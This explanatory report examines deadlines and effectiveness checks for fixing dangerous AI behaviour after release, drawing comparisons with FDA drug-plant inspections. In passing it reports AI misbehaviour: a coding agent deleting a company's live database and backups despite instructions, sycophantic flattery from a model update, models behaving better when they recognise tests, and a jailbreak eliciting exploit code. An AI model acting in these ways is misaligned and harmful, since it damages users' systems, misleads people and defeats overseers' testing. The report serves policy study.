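# Deadlines for fixing dangerous AI behaviour found after release, and how to check that the fixes hold

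## What it means to fix an AI model that is already in use

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, test each model before release, but the tests miss some flaws. Some are found only after millions of people are using the model or other firms have built products on it. The developer then has to repair a model that people already depend on. Someone, such as the developer, a large customer or a government, has to decide how quickly the repair must be made, who checks it, and what stronger measures follow if it fails (known as escalation). Other industries have used deadlines like these for decades, but the practice is new in AI, where even the word "fixed" has several meanings.

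*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons why testing before release will never catch everything. Testers cannot try every way the public will use a general-purpose model, and some faults appear only when a model interacts with other software. Others arise after release, because developers keep updating their models and users keep finding tools that make them more capable. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would.

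### Dangerous behaviour found after release

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects. It defines an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A deadline can therefore start when a flaw is discovered, before any incident.

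One kind of dangerous flaw lets people misuse a model despite its safeguards, usually through a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that the safeguards fail to stop. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The finding led to US export controls and the model's withdrawal for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same things.

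Sometimes a model behaves badly without an attacker provoking it. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, add the risk of unauthorised action. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential mismatch during a routine job for the software company PocketOS and responded by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database and its backups. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating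 Guardrails*. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the incident register of the OECD, an intergovernmental body.

### The available fixes, from fast to slow

The bluntest fix is to restrict or withdraw access to the model. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of prompts per hour, switch off features such as web browsing, forbid high-stakes uses or pull the model from the market. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for much else to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate longer once a model is built into many other products. Withdrawing access doesn't change the model itself, so the flaw will still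 be there if access is restored. A rollback, which puts an earlier version back into service, removes the faulty version but doesn't change the training process that produced it.

Changing a model's instructions can be just as fast. The system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation, and rewriting it takes minutes. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday after the update and began its rollback on the Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so fixes can be ranked by speed only roughly. New instructions change what the model reads but not its learned tendencies. They also don't reliably prevent dangerous behaviour, as PocketOS discovered.

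A safeguard classifier takes longer, because somebody has to train it. It is a separate, smaller AI system that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained an improved one against the Fable 5 jailbreak in the weeks after the export controls, and reports that it stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. A classifier does not remove any of the model's abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for a small group of trusted security partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone who gets past the classifier can therefore use those abilities, though a narrow jailbreak may open up only one of them. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past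 safeguards about half the time.

Retraining is the only one of these fixes that changes the model itself. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer can train on better examples or change the reward signals, which are the scores that make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. Retraining is the fix that can correct a fault that came from training, but it is usually the slowest. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly deleting the capability to produce them. A retrained model may still be able to produce such outputs but be much less likely to do so.

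### Why nobody can recall open weights

All these fixes assume that the developer still controls the model, but some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. System prompts and classifiers run alongside the weights, so a person with a private copy can leave them out. Others can also retrain the model to bypass safeguards trained into the weights, as CFG's *Beyond the binary* explains. The developer may publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work and their owners don't have to replace them. O'Brien and colleagues excluded models with published weights from their framework, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable".

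Open-weight models leave a large gap in any system of deadlines, because an order to fix one can reach the developer's hosted service, download page and next release, but not the copies people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. Its 2026 edition, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, found misuse of open-weight models especially hard to prevent and trace.

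### Containment, root cause and proof

Remediation here means everything done to end a known flaw, from the first emergency measure to a lasting fix that somebody has checked. O'Brien and colleagues use the word only for the repair. A single deadline for "fixing" a flaw tends to combine three tasks that need very different amounts of time.

Containment limits the harm quickly without removing the cause. OpenAI contained the GPT-4o problem within about two days of recognising it, but took longer to find the root cause, the underlying fault that will produce the problem again if only the symptom is treated. On 2 May, with the old version back in service, OpenAI had only an early assessment, which was that several changes that had each looked beneficial seemed to have made the model sycophantic in combination. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,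 which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes had weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A rollback does not stop the next update from repeating that mistake, so OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to core training.

The cause may also lie outside the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. The cloud provider's interface let a single call erase a volume without confirmation, the backups were stored on that same volume, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent move from a test environment to the live one. If Crane is right, a deadline that applied only to the model's developer would not have covered most of the problem.

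Someone then has to show that the fix works and keeps working. An effectiveness check is a later test, planned in advance, for this purpose. Ideally it includes a held-out test, which the developer has not seen and so cannot have fitted the fix to. No suitable test existed for GPT-4o, since nothing in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update, though a few expert testers felt that something was off. Without a measure of sycophancy, OpenAI could not have caught the flaw or proved that it had been fixed.

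Setting a deadline that leaves time only for containment encourages the developer to stop there. If the only deadline is long enough to retrain the model and prove that the fix works, the public remains exposed in the meantime.

### Four ways a fix can fail

1. Nobody carries it out.
2. It covers only the reported case.
3. It fades, or a later change undoes it.
4. It causes new harm, such as refusals of legitimate requests.

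Fixes that never happen need not involve bad faith. The report may not arrive: Longpre and colleagues found that researchers often do not know where to send one, and that the organisations receiving reports rarely pass them on, even when the same flaw affects several developers' models. Or the flaw joins a queue. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose a system has *M* distinct flaws, each round of use brings up one situation at random, and an attempted repair succeeds with probability *p*. A failed repair goes onto a backlog, because the next round brings something else to deal with. After *t* rounds the expected backlog is

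*M* × [(1 − *p*/*M*)^*t* − (1 − 1/*M*)^*t*],

which is the number of flaws still unfixed minus the number that nobody has yet met. With 1,000 flaws and an 80% success rate, the backlog peaks at about 82 known, unfixed flaws, a little after round 1,100. Real developers can of course go back to old failures, but only by taking time from new ones.

Narrow fixes are harder to spot because the reported problem does go away, while variants, which are changed forms of the same failure, remain. Chang and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars. After a fatal crash into a parked firetruck in 2023, they found no further reports of firetruck crashes and infer that the manufacturer had probably patched that scenario. In 2025 the same driving system was in a crash with a parked school bus. To a driver the two situations are the same, because in both a public service vehicle has stopped in traffic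 and there may be people on foot nearby. If the firetruck scenario had been patched, the school bus crash would be a recurrence, the return of a flaw or of another with the same root cause after a fix was supposedly complete. The evidence for the patch is thin, since an absence of reports can have other explanations, but the pattern is plausible.

In their mathematical model, repairing flaws one at a time takes on average (*M*/*p*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*) rounds, where *M* is the number of flaws and *p* is the chance that a repair succeeds. That is about 9,400 rounds for the 1,000 flaws above, because the last few take so long to turn up. If the flaws fall into 50 equal groups, each with a common cause, and the developer repairs a whole group at once, the same formula with 50 in place of 1,000 gives about 560 rounds, even if such repairs succeed only 40% of the time. This advantage depends on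 the assumption that flaws share causes, and it shrinks as they share fewer.

A later change can also undo a fix that worked. Engineers call it a regression when a change brings back an old flaw or introduces a new one. In July 2025, an update to the code behind Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought a set of retired instructions back into use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. A repair can also miss the next model, as a harmless case at OpenAI shows. Some of its models had picked up a habit of mentioning goblins, which the company traced to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. It removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and the habit rose again in that model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes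 the remedy, an added instruction in its coding tool Codex, and gives users a command for running Codex without it. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's warning that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data.

When a fix causes new harm, it is most often by blocking too much. Anthropic's improved cybersecurity classifier flagged more innocent coding and debugging requests than the old one. Fable 5 launched with almost every biology query blocked, so people asking about their lab results got answers from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% two months later. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that the later model has 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of that improvement came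 from loosening the rules, since the company now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, which is much of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

Ordinary test scores can fail to reveal this kind of damage. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 400 confirmed jailbreak failures from eight open models. For each failure, they generated 19 harmful variants, which a good patch should also stop, and 10 harmless prompts with similar structure or wording, which it should let through. They tested four methods of activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs without changing its weights. Methods that stopped most of the harmful variants could also make the model refuse many of the harmless prompts, while its score on a standard test of general knowledge hardly changed. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing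 Approaches* (2025) found that training-based repairs also tend to introduce regressions elsewhere, though they often work well on the target fault.

### Why drug factories are a useful comparison

Records of fixes to AI models already in use cover only a few years, and most come from the developers themselves. Drug manufacturing has decades of records for comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives factories deadlines for correcting problems its inspectors find and sometimes inspects them again, so its files offer some evidence of whether promised corrections were made and whether the faults came back. In both fields, the fault often lies in a process rather than one bad batch, the company knows far more than the inspector, and companies are tempted to make quick, visible corrections. However, few production lines could change as quickly as GPT-4o, which OpenAI gave five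 major updates in its first year. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

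## How FDA sets dates for correction, and what auditors found when they checked

FDA sets firm deadlines for drug companies to answer its letters, but it usually lets them propose when they will finish repairs. Inspectors then have to return to check whether the company did what it promised. Government auditors examined this system at foreign factories in 2008 and 2022, and FDA was responsible for much of the delay they found.

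### From inspection to close-out

FDA inspects some factories routinely and others "for cause", because it suspects a serious quality problem or wants to check earlier corrections. On the last day of an inspection, the inspectors give the company a list of the problems they found, called a Form 483. FDA later grades the inspection. The worst grade, official action indicated (OAI), means unacceptable compliance and can lead to a public warning letter. Voluntary action indicated (VAI) means FDA found problems but leaves the company to correct them, and no action indicated (NAI) is a pass.

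Most of the time limits below come from FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024) and a 2017 agreement between FDA offices. The agreement's limits appear in *The Food and Drug Administration's Foreign For-Cause Drug Inspection Program* (2022), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS).

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
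| List of observations (Form 483) | FDA | Last day of the inspection |
| Reply to the Form 483 | Company | 15 business days |
| Inspection report and proposed grade | FDA | 45 days after the inspection |
| Final grade | FDA | 45 days after receiving the report |
| Warning letter or meeting with managers | FDA | 6 months after the inspection |
| Reply to the warning letter | Company | 15 working days |
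| Repair | Company | The date in the company's own schedule |
| Follow-up inspection | FDA | "Promptly" after that date |
| Close-out letter | FDA | 65 working days after it has the information it needs |

Both 15-day limits are for a reply. In a typical warning letter, FDA asks what the company has done so far and, if the work will take longer than 15 working days, asks for the reasons and a schedule. The company therefore proposes its own deadline. This makes some sense, because a factory can rewrite a procedure in days but may need far longer to rebuild a sterile filling line. The risk is that the company proposes whatever date suits it. When FDA staff decide whether a promised repair is enough to avoid a warning letter, they are supposed to consider whether the timetable is appropriate and whether the company is keeping to it.

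FDA regards a warning letter as "informal and advisory", meaning that it doesn't commit the agency to act and that, in FDA's view, a company cannot sue over it. The letter's force comes from the threat of stronger measures. An import alert allows FDA staff at the border to detain a foreign plant's drugs without examining them. FDA can also ask a court to seize products or order a company to stop, and some companies agree to a consent decree, which is a court order with binding dates.

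FDA can also refuse to approve new drugs from the plant without going to court. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* for fiscal year 2025 covers nearly 10,000 applications and supplements that required a check of the plant. FDA held up 12% of them because of concerns about the plant, and in more than half of those cases the plant already had an OAI grade or a provisional one. For a company with new products awaiting approval, the risk of such a delay is probably a stronger reason to finish a repair than the letter is.

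The procedure ends with a close-out letter, FDA's formal finding that the company has corrected the violations. FDA issues these only for warning letters sent since 1 September 2009, and only after the company has made the corrections, not just promised them, and FDA has verified them. FDA usually verifies corrections through a follow-up inspection, but it can accept sufficiently detailed documents instead. If the follow-up finds a different significant violation, FDA should not close the case, even if the company has fixed all the original violations. If an inspection after the close-out shows that the corrections were inadequate or did not last, FDA treats the violations as serious and may take enforcement action without another warning.

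### An eye-drop factory with two warning letters

In August 2023, FDA sent a warning letter to K.C. Pharmaceuticals, which makes sterile eye drops in Pomona, California (*K.C. Pharmaceuticals Inc*, 2023). It sent the letter partly because of faulty smoke studies, tests in which technicians release smoke near a filling line to see whether clean air is protecting the open containers. K.C. acknowledged that inspectors had raised this fault before and promised to correct it thoroughly with help from an outside consultant.

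The plant failed its media fills in June, September and November 2024. In these rehearsals, staff run the line with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug and check whether microbes grow. K.C. kept making and releasing eye drops. It did not announce a recall of products made between March and November 2024 until 18 February 2026, five days after FDA had finished another inspection and more than 15 months after the third failure.

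FDA issued the second warning letter in August, published as *K.C. Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026). FDA concluded that the company's earlier corrections had been "neither effective nor durable". It again found faults in the smoke studies. In some, the camera was behind the operator, so nobody could see how the operator's movements affected the airflow.

FDA called the company's reply to the Form 483 inadequate nine times in this letter, most often because K.C. had promised to do things properly in future without working out what the fault meant for products already on the market. Another reason was that K.C. had treated a design problem as a training problem. Inspectors had seen shorter operators open the protective barrier around the filling line to reach awkward spots, while taller operators used the equipment provided. K.C. promised retraining, but FDA objected that the company had not explained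 how supervisors would ensure people followed the procedure, and had not reconsidered the design of a line that required so much reaching in.

FDA now wants more than a corrected procedure. It asked K.C. for an independent assessment of every contamination hazard, a dated repair plan, and comprehensive changes to the design of its filling lines and cleanrooms. It also asked for a series of corrective and preventive actions (CAPA), which means correcting a fault, removing its cause and stopping it from coming back. Before K.C. tries to clear its record with FDA, a consultant should audit the whole operation and evaluate whether those actions are complete and effective. This makes the company responsible for the first round of checking, and the company also chooses and pays the consultant. K.C. had promised to use a consultant in 2023 as well, so outside help doesn't guarantee a lasting fix.

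FDA made similar demands in other letters from 2026. In *Ava Inc* (2026), which concerns unreliable laboratory records at an Illinois plant, the agency asked the company to commit to yearly outside audits for at least two years after the repairs, to help evaluate whether the repairs work. *Jabil Inc* (2026) concerns mould at a sterile-drug plant in Maryland. After finding mould on a filling line in June 2025, the plant's investigators wrote that there had never been any in that critical area, although the company's own files showed the same mould on the same line in March 2024. FDA told Jabil that new procedures and training would not be enough on their own.

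FDA's second warning letter to K.C. seems inconsistent with the agency's own manual, which advises against sending a firm a second letter for the same or similar violations. The manual allows exceptions, but it gives repeated violations as an example of when FDA will take enforcement action without necessarily sending a letter. It is hard to tell from outside why FDA wrote again. K.C. had agreed to suspend production of the drugs in question, which removed the most urgent danger. But it had failed to correct the same fault at least twice, and FDA again asked it for a plan within 15 working days.

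### What happened after 15 warning letters

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Drug Safety* (2008) covers all 15 warning letters that FDA sent to foreign drug plants after inspections in fiscal years 2002 to 2007. The audit predates close-out letters, so FDA had looser rules then for deciding when a violation was corrected.

By July 2008, FDA had accepted the corrections at 11 of the 15 plants. For seven of them it relied on information from the company, sometimes only an outline of what the company planned to do, and it typically accepted the corrections within four months of the warning letter. FDA inspected three other plants before accepting their corrections, between 8 and 21 months after the letter. For the last plant, it accepted a private consultant's inspection.

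FDA later returned to four of the 11 plants to see whether they were still complying. Its staff had recommended inspecting three of them within a year, but inspectors arrived about four to five years after the inspections that had led to the letters, and they came because the plants were named in applications for new drugs. FDA inspected the fourth plant within two years, as recommended.

At three of the four plants, inspectors confirmed that the company had made the corrections it had promised. They also found other deficiencies at those plants, although none serious enough for a new warning letter. The companies may have corrected the faults on FDA's list without fixing what caused them, but such findings are common. About 62% of FDA's foreign inspections over roughly the same period ended in a VAI or OAI grade. If each of these four visits had the same chance of ending that way, all four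 would do so about 15% of the time. Four visits are too few to show whether plants that had received a warning letter did better or worse than others.

GAO's findings on inspections before the warning letters are more worrying. FDA had previously inspected 12 of the 15 plants and found deficiencies at 11, nearly all graded VAI, which left the correction to the company. At seven of the 12, inspectors found the same deficiencies again during the inspection that led to the warning letter.

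GAO started from plants that had ended up with a warning letter, so its count leaves out any plant that corrected its faults after a VAI grade and stayed out of trouble. Seven out of 12 is therefore not a recurrence rate for drug plants in general. It does show that leaving a correction to the company, and waiting one to seven years before the next inspection, allowed some faults to persist until they were serious.

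### FDA's own missed deadlines

In its 2022 audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General compared how quickly FDA acted before and after a 2017 reform. As part of the reform, FDA reorganised its inspectors by type of product instead of by region, and its offices agreed on the time limits for grades and letters in the table above. The auditors reviewed every foreign for-cause drug inspection in two 15-month periods, covering 64 inspections before the reform and 68 after it.

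| Average time | 2016 to early 2017 | 2018 to early 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection to final grade | 185 days | 99 days |
| Inspection to warning letter | 219 days (12 letters) | 193 days (9 letters) |
| Inspection to meeting with managers | 247 days | 162 days |
| Inspection to import alert | 84 days (9 alerts) | 136 days (8 alerts) |
| OAI grade and any action to follow-up inspection | 329 days (11 plants) | 460 days (6 plants) |

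After the reform, FDA finished its paperwork faster but did not make return visits any sooner. It still missed its 90-day limit for grades in 40% of cases and its six-month limit for warning letters in three cases out of nine. One of those three letters took more than nine months, and during that time the plant's drugs remained on sale and buyers could not know about the violations.

The rise from 329 to 460 days is based on very few plants, and the later waits ranged from 240 to 843 days. The pandemic must explain part of the rise, because the auditors counted follow-up visits until September 2021 and FDA had largely paused inspections in March 2020. But the average leaves out any plant that was still waiting for a visit, so the true delay may have been longer. The audit also had no comparison group, such as domestic or routine inspections, so it cannot show whether the reform caused the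 faster grading or whether FDA was speeding up anyway. Because every inspection was for cause, the times may not be typical of ordinary plants.

In one case in the audit, FDA issued an import alert for a foreign plant 248 days after inspecting it, and drugs from the plant entered the US supply during that time. FDA graded the plant OAI and met its managers 136 days after the inspection. The company replied eight days later. FDA judged the reply inadequate, then took another 104 days to issue the alert. FDA told the auditors that the case was an outlier because the alert rested partly on the company's poor reply. That may explain why FDA could not issue the alert before the reply, but it doesn't explain the 104 days that followed.

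FDA blamed its delays on limited resources, competing inspections, family emergencies, computer problems and government shutdowns. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), FDA carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it was losing investigators faster than it could hire them, and many of those who remained were inexperienced. Quality inspections have since risen, from 972 in fiscal year 2024 to 1,248 in 2025. Almost all of the increase was in the United States, where inspections rose from 432 to 702, while foreign inspections rose by six, to 546.

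Time limits seem to lead FDA to act just before they expire, which is perhaps not what was intended. In the period of GAO's first audit, FDA's policy was to send a warning letter within four months, and the 15 letters took an average of 119 days, calculated from their dates. The limit for drug plants is now six months. FDA sent its 2026 letters to Ava, Jabil and K.C. 175, 174 and 180 days after their inspections, all in about the last ten days allowed. Three letters prove little, but people commonly use all the time they are given. Companies also act close to their limit, and Ava and Jabil each answered their Form 483 on the fifteenth business day.

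### Inspections that companies know about in advance

A follow-up inspection is a good test of a repair only if inspectors see the factory as it normally runs. After the 2017 reform, FDA gave advance notice of at least 54 of the 68 inspections in the audit, on average 57 days before the inspectors arrived. Of those 54 inspections, 32 (59%) were at plants with a previous OAI grade. In one case FDA gave about three months' notice to a plant whose previous inspection had ended in a warning letter.

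The auditors pointed out that a plant with this much notice could correct its faults just for the visit, hide them or destroy records. Investigators have told GAO that notice makes it harder to see how a plant operates from day to day. The same worry arises with AI models that recognise when they are being tested, except that FDA tells the company the inspection date.

FDA has practical reasons for giving notice of foreign inspections. Inspectors who arrive unannounced may find that the plant is closed for a holiday, isn't making the drug in question or has nobody available who speaks English. Unannounced visits can also be politically sensitive. These are fair reasons for some notice before a first visit to a distant plant, but they are much weaker for a visit to check whether a known offender has changed, especially as reasons to give weeks of notice.

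Nobody has good evidence of how much difference advance notice makes. FDA could not provide the data to test whether plants did better when they knew inspectors were coming, because its records were incomplete. Unannounced visits fell from 10 of 64 inspections before the reform to 6 of 68 after it, but FDA could not say whether it had announced another 11 in the first period and 8 in the second. In June 2020, it added a required field to its tracking system to record whether an inspection was announced. It also dropped an instruction to consider a plant's history when deciding whether to give notice, and the auditors feared that this change would lead to fewer surprise visits.

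FDA now inspects some foreign sites without warning, and was running a pilot programme of such inspections by May 2024. *FDA warns drugmakers in US, Japan, and India for GMP issues* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency sent a warning letter to the Indian ingredient maker Alchymars after an unannounced inspection.

In fiscal year 2025, FDA gave an OAI grade to 8% of the Chinese plants it inspected, 17.9% of the Indian ones and 21.6% of the American ones. The gap between the Chinese and American rates hints at an effect of long notice abroad, but differences in which plants FDA chose to inspect could also produce it. Indian plants are also far from Washington, yet their rate was closer to the American one.

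### Counting repeat violations

None of the official reports discussed here gives the share of corrected violations that return, which would be the most useful number for judging FDA's deadlines. FDA's quality report gives the grades of 1,309 inspections in fiscal year 2025: 18% ended in an OAI grade, 60% in a VAI grade and 22% in a pass. It doesn't show how many of the OAI plants had been graded OAI before, how many inspections found an old fault, how many companies received a second warning letter or how long cases took to close.

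Congress does not require FDA to include those numbers in its yearly report on inspections. The legal requirements, reprinted in FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, cover the number of registered plants, the number and type of inspections, their cost and FDA's use of foreign regulators' inspections, but not whether any plant had improved.

FDA publishes its warning letters and posts a notice when it closes one out, so an outsider could work out how long cases take. The rate of repeat OAI grades is harder to measure reliably over long periods, because old records disagree. In 2008 GAO compared two FDA databases and found that 53% of the foreign inspections marked OAI in one were marked VAI in the other. FDA officials thought that staff had sometimes failed to update one database after the final decision.

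Individual cases show that violations recur, but not how often. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations, informed consent failure* describes a drug company that FDA had cited for similar violations in 2016 and 2020, and that had proposed specific repairs in its replies. A fault can also appear at a company's other sites, and a count that treats each factory separately would miss the connection. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China and the US for GMP issues*, reports that FDA found violations at a plant of the Indian company Eugia similar to those at two other facilities in its network, both of which already had OAI grades. FDA blamed the company's management for the repeated failures. Calculating how often violations recur would require a total to compare such cases with, and the number of warning letters varies with how much FDA inspects. FDA sent 105 in fiscal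 year 2024, the most since 2019, and GMP Publishing's *FDA 2024 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* attributes this to more intensive inspection.

The law does require FDA to count its return visits to one small group of plants, called outsourcing facilities. These mix drugs in bulk, mainly for hospitals and clinics, and Congress brought them under closer federal oversight in 2013. If FDA finds a material violation at one, it charges a fee for each reinspection ($19,465 in fiscal year 2025) until it is satisfied that the facility has dealt with the problem. According to FDA's *Annual Report to Congress Compounding Quality Act*, 17 of the 42 inspections that year were reinspections, compared with 13 of 33 the year before. Six of the 17 fees were still unpaid at the end of the year. The report does not give the number of facilities that passed.

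## What statistical studies show about drug plants between inspections

FDA doesn't publish how often corrected violations return, but researchers have used its inspection records to study how plants change between visits. Compliance seems to get worse the longer a plant goes without an inspection. It is harder to tell whether a bad grade makes a plant more reliable afterwards, because FDA gives its worst grades to plants that already have problems.

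### How compliance decays

Anand, Gray and Siemsen (2012), in *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, studied how well drug plants around the world follow the everyday procedures that protect product quality. Outsiders can't watch this directly, so the researchers compared the results of FDA inspections over time. Results tended to be worse after a long gap between inspections than after a short one. The researchers found this decay across the industry, though more at some plants than at others, and found that inspections halt it.

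In simplified form, the part of their model that deals with time is

inspection result = *a* + *b* × ln(*T*) + *c* × *V* × ln(*T*).

*T* is the time since the last inspection. *V* is 1 if that inspection ended in a VAI grade, which leaves the correction to the company, and 0 if it did not. The number *b* measures decay, and *c* is how much a previous VAI grade changes it. Because the model uses the logarithm of time, going from one year to two has the same effect as going from two years to four. If that is right, each extra year adds less decay than the one before, which is a reason to check a repair soon after the company finishes it. But the logarithm is a modelling choice, and real decay may follow a different curve.

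*Erratum*, by Anand, Gray and Siemsen, makes only one change to the study, correcting the value of *c* in the published table from −0.037 to 0.037. Higher scores are worse, so the corrected sign means that plants decay faster after a VAI grade, not more slowly as the original sign implied. Faster decay would fit GAO's 2008 finding that FDA had left several plants to correct faults that later contributed to warning letters. However, the erratum gives no standard error, so it doesn't show whether the difference is more than noise.

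Plants might do better soon after an inspection because they have repaired faults, or because their staff are more careful for a while. The difference matters for deadlines, since a repair can last but extra care tends to fade. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand blames complacency and urges companies to inspect themselves more. Either explanation would produce better results soon after an inspection, so the model can't distinguish between them.

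Mergers, as well as time, appeared to make routines decay, which Anand attributes to power struggles and fear of losing jobs. Acquisitions appeared to halt this decay, perhaps because the buyer is usually a healthier company with better quality control. In the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014), Siemsen recommends that the FDA inspect a plant whenever it goes through a merger. Checks on a fixed timetable would miss changes like these.

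The study's main weakness is that FDA chooses when to inspect. If it returns sooner to plants it distrusts, many plants with short gaps between inspections will be bad ones, and the study will underestimate decay. The study will overestimate decay if FDA returns to long-neglected plants only after a complaint. The economist Richard Manning, commenting in the same publication, added that the data could not support comparisons beyond the United States and Europe, although drug manufacturing was growing fastest in Asia. He also asked whether decay is faster at makers of cheap generic drugs because they have less money to spend on quality.

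### What happened when inspections stopped

The pandemic was, in principle, a better test. The FDA stopped most foreign inspections in 2020 for reasons unrelated to plant quality, so the gaps between inspections grew at good and bad plants alike.

*FDA Global Drug Inspections* (Cuddy, Lu and Ridley, 2023) analysed inspections from 2012 to 2022. In 2022, foreign inspections were still 79% below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35% below, although drug production and imports had not fallen and FDA's budget and staffing had held steady. The researchers report in *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections* (Duke's Fuqua School of Business) that the number of days spent inspecting had recovered, but inspectors were visiting fewer plants. Fortune (2024) reported that FDA had not inspected about 2,000 plants since before the pandemic.

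Cuddy and colleagues found that compliance was lower when more time had passed since the last inspection, which agrees with the 2012 study. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in an OAI grade, and both figures had doubled by 2021, according to *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023). They rose even though FDA was announcing all its inspections in advance, which should have given plants time to fix problems.

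The plants that FDA inspected during the pandemic were not a fair sample. They were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as the plants it did not inspect. The researchers accept that this may explain the rise in OAI grades, though I doubt it explains the whole rise.

 

Doubling the share of inspections that went to plants with a bad history would, by itself, double the OAI rate only if plants with clean histories never received that grade, which is hard to believe. But FDA may also have chosen plants because of complaints or other warnings that don't appear in their inspection history, so the doubling isn't clear evidence that plants got worse. A more convincing study would compare plants that were due for an inspection just before the pause with similar plants that were due just after it.

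### Grades tell less when the same inspector returns

Both studies treat FDA's grades as a measure of quality. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) checked whether the grades predict product recalls. The plants they studied made medical devices, not drugs, but FDA uses the same three grades for both. The researchers linked 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls and used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of recalls.

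The grades predicted recalls. In a version of the model that leaves out how well the inspector knew the plant, the recall rate was about 24% lower after a VAI grade than after an OAI grade, and about 34% lower after an NAI grade. But the grades became less informative when the same inspector returned. Estimates in the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* imply that the difference between grades had roughly disappeared by an inspector's third visit. Recalls also became more common whatever the grade. The recall rate was 21% higher after an inspector's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third.

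Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) reports Ball's explanation that inspectors may become complacent. Familiar inspectors were about as likely as new ones to give an OAI grade, so any complacency was not simply leniency. They may have looked in the same places each time, or the plant may have learned what they looked for.

Another possibility is that the FDA keeps sending the same inspector to difficult plants. The appendix offers some evidence against this, because a plant's previous grade did not predict whether its inspector had been there before. When a different inspector had visited in between, a repeat visit was also associated with about 40% fewer recalls, not more. Rotating inspectors therefore looks promising and fairly cheap. The press release carried in DOTmed's *New study reveals medical device recall rates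 linked to frequency* (2017) estimates that rotation could prevent 100 device recalls a year, but that figure depends on familiarity causing the recalls.

An evaluator who tests one developer's AI models year after year could have the same problem, though a study of device plants can only suggest it.

### Does strict enforcement cause drug shortages?

After inspectors found workers inventing test results at an Intas plant in Ahmedabad, India, the company suggested pausing production for the US while it dealt with the problems. FDA advised against a pause because it feared more shortages, according to an anonymous source in a Bloomberg story carried by The Business Standard. Inspectors had found similar problems in 2019.

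GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2016) and Stomberg's *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity* (2018) give some support to FDA's reported fear. *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (Wang, Ball and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. The three studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they first appear to.

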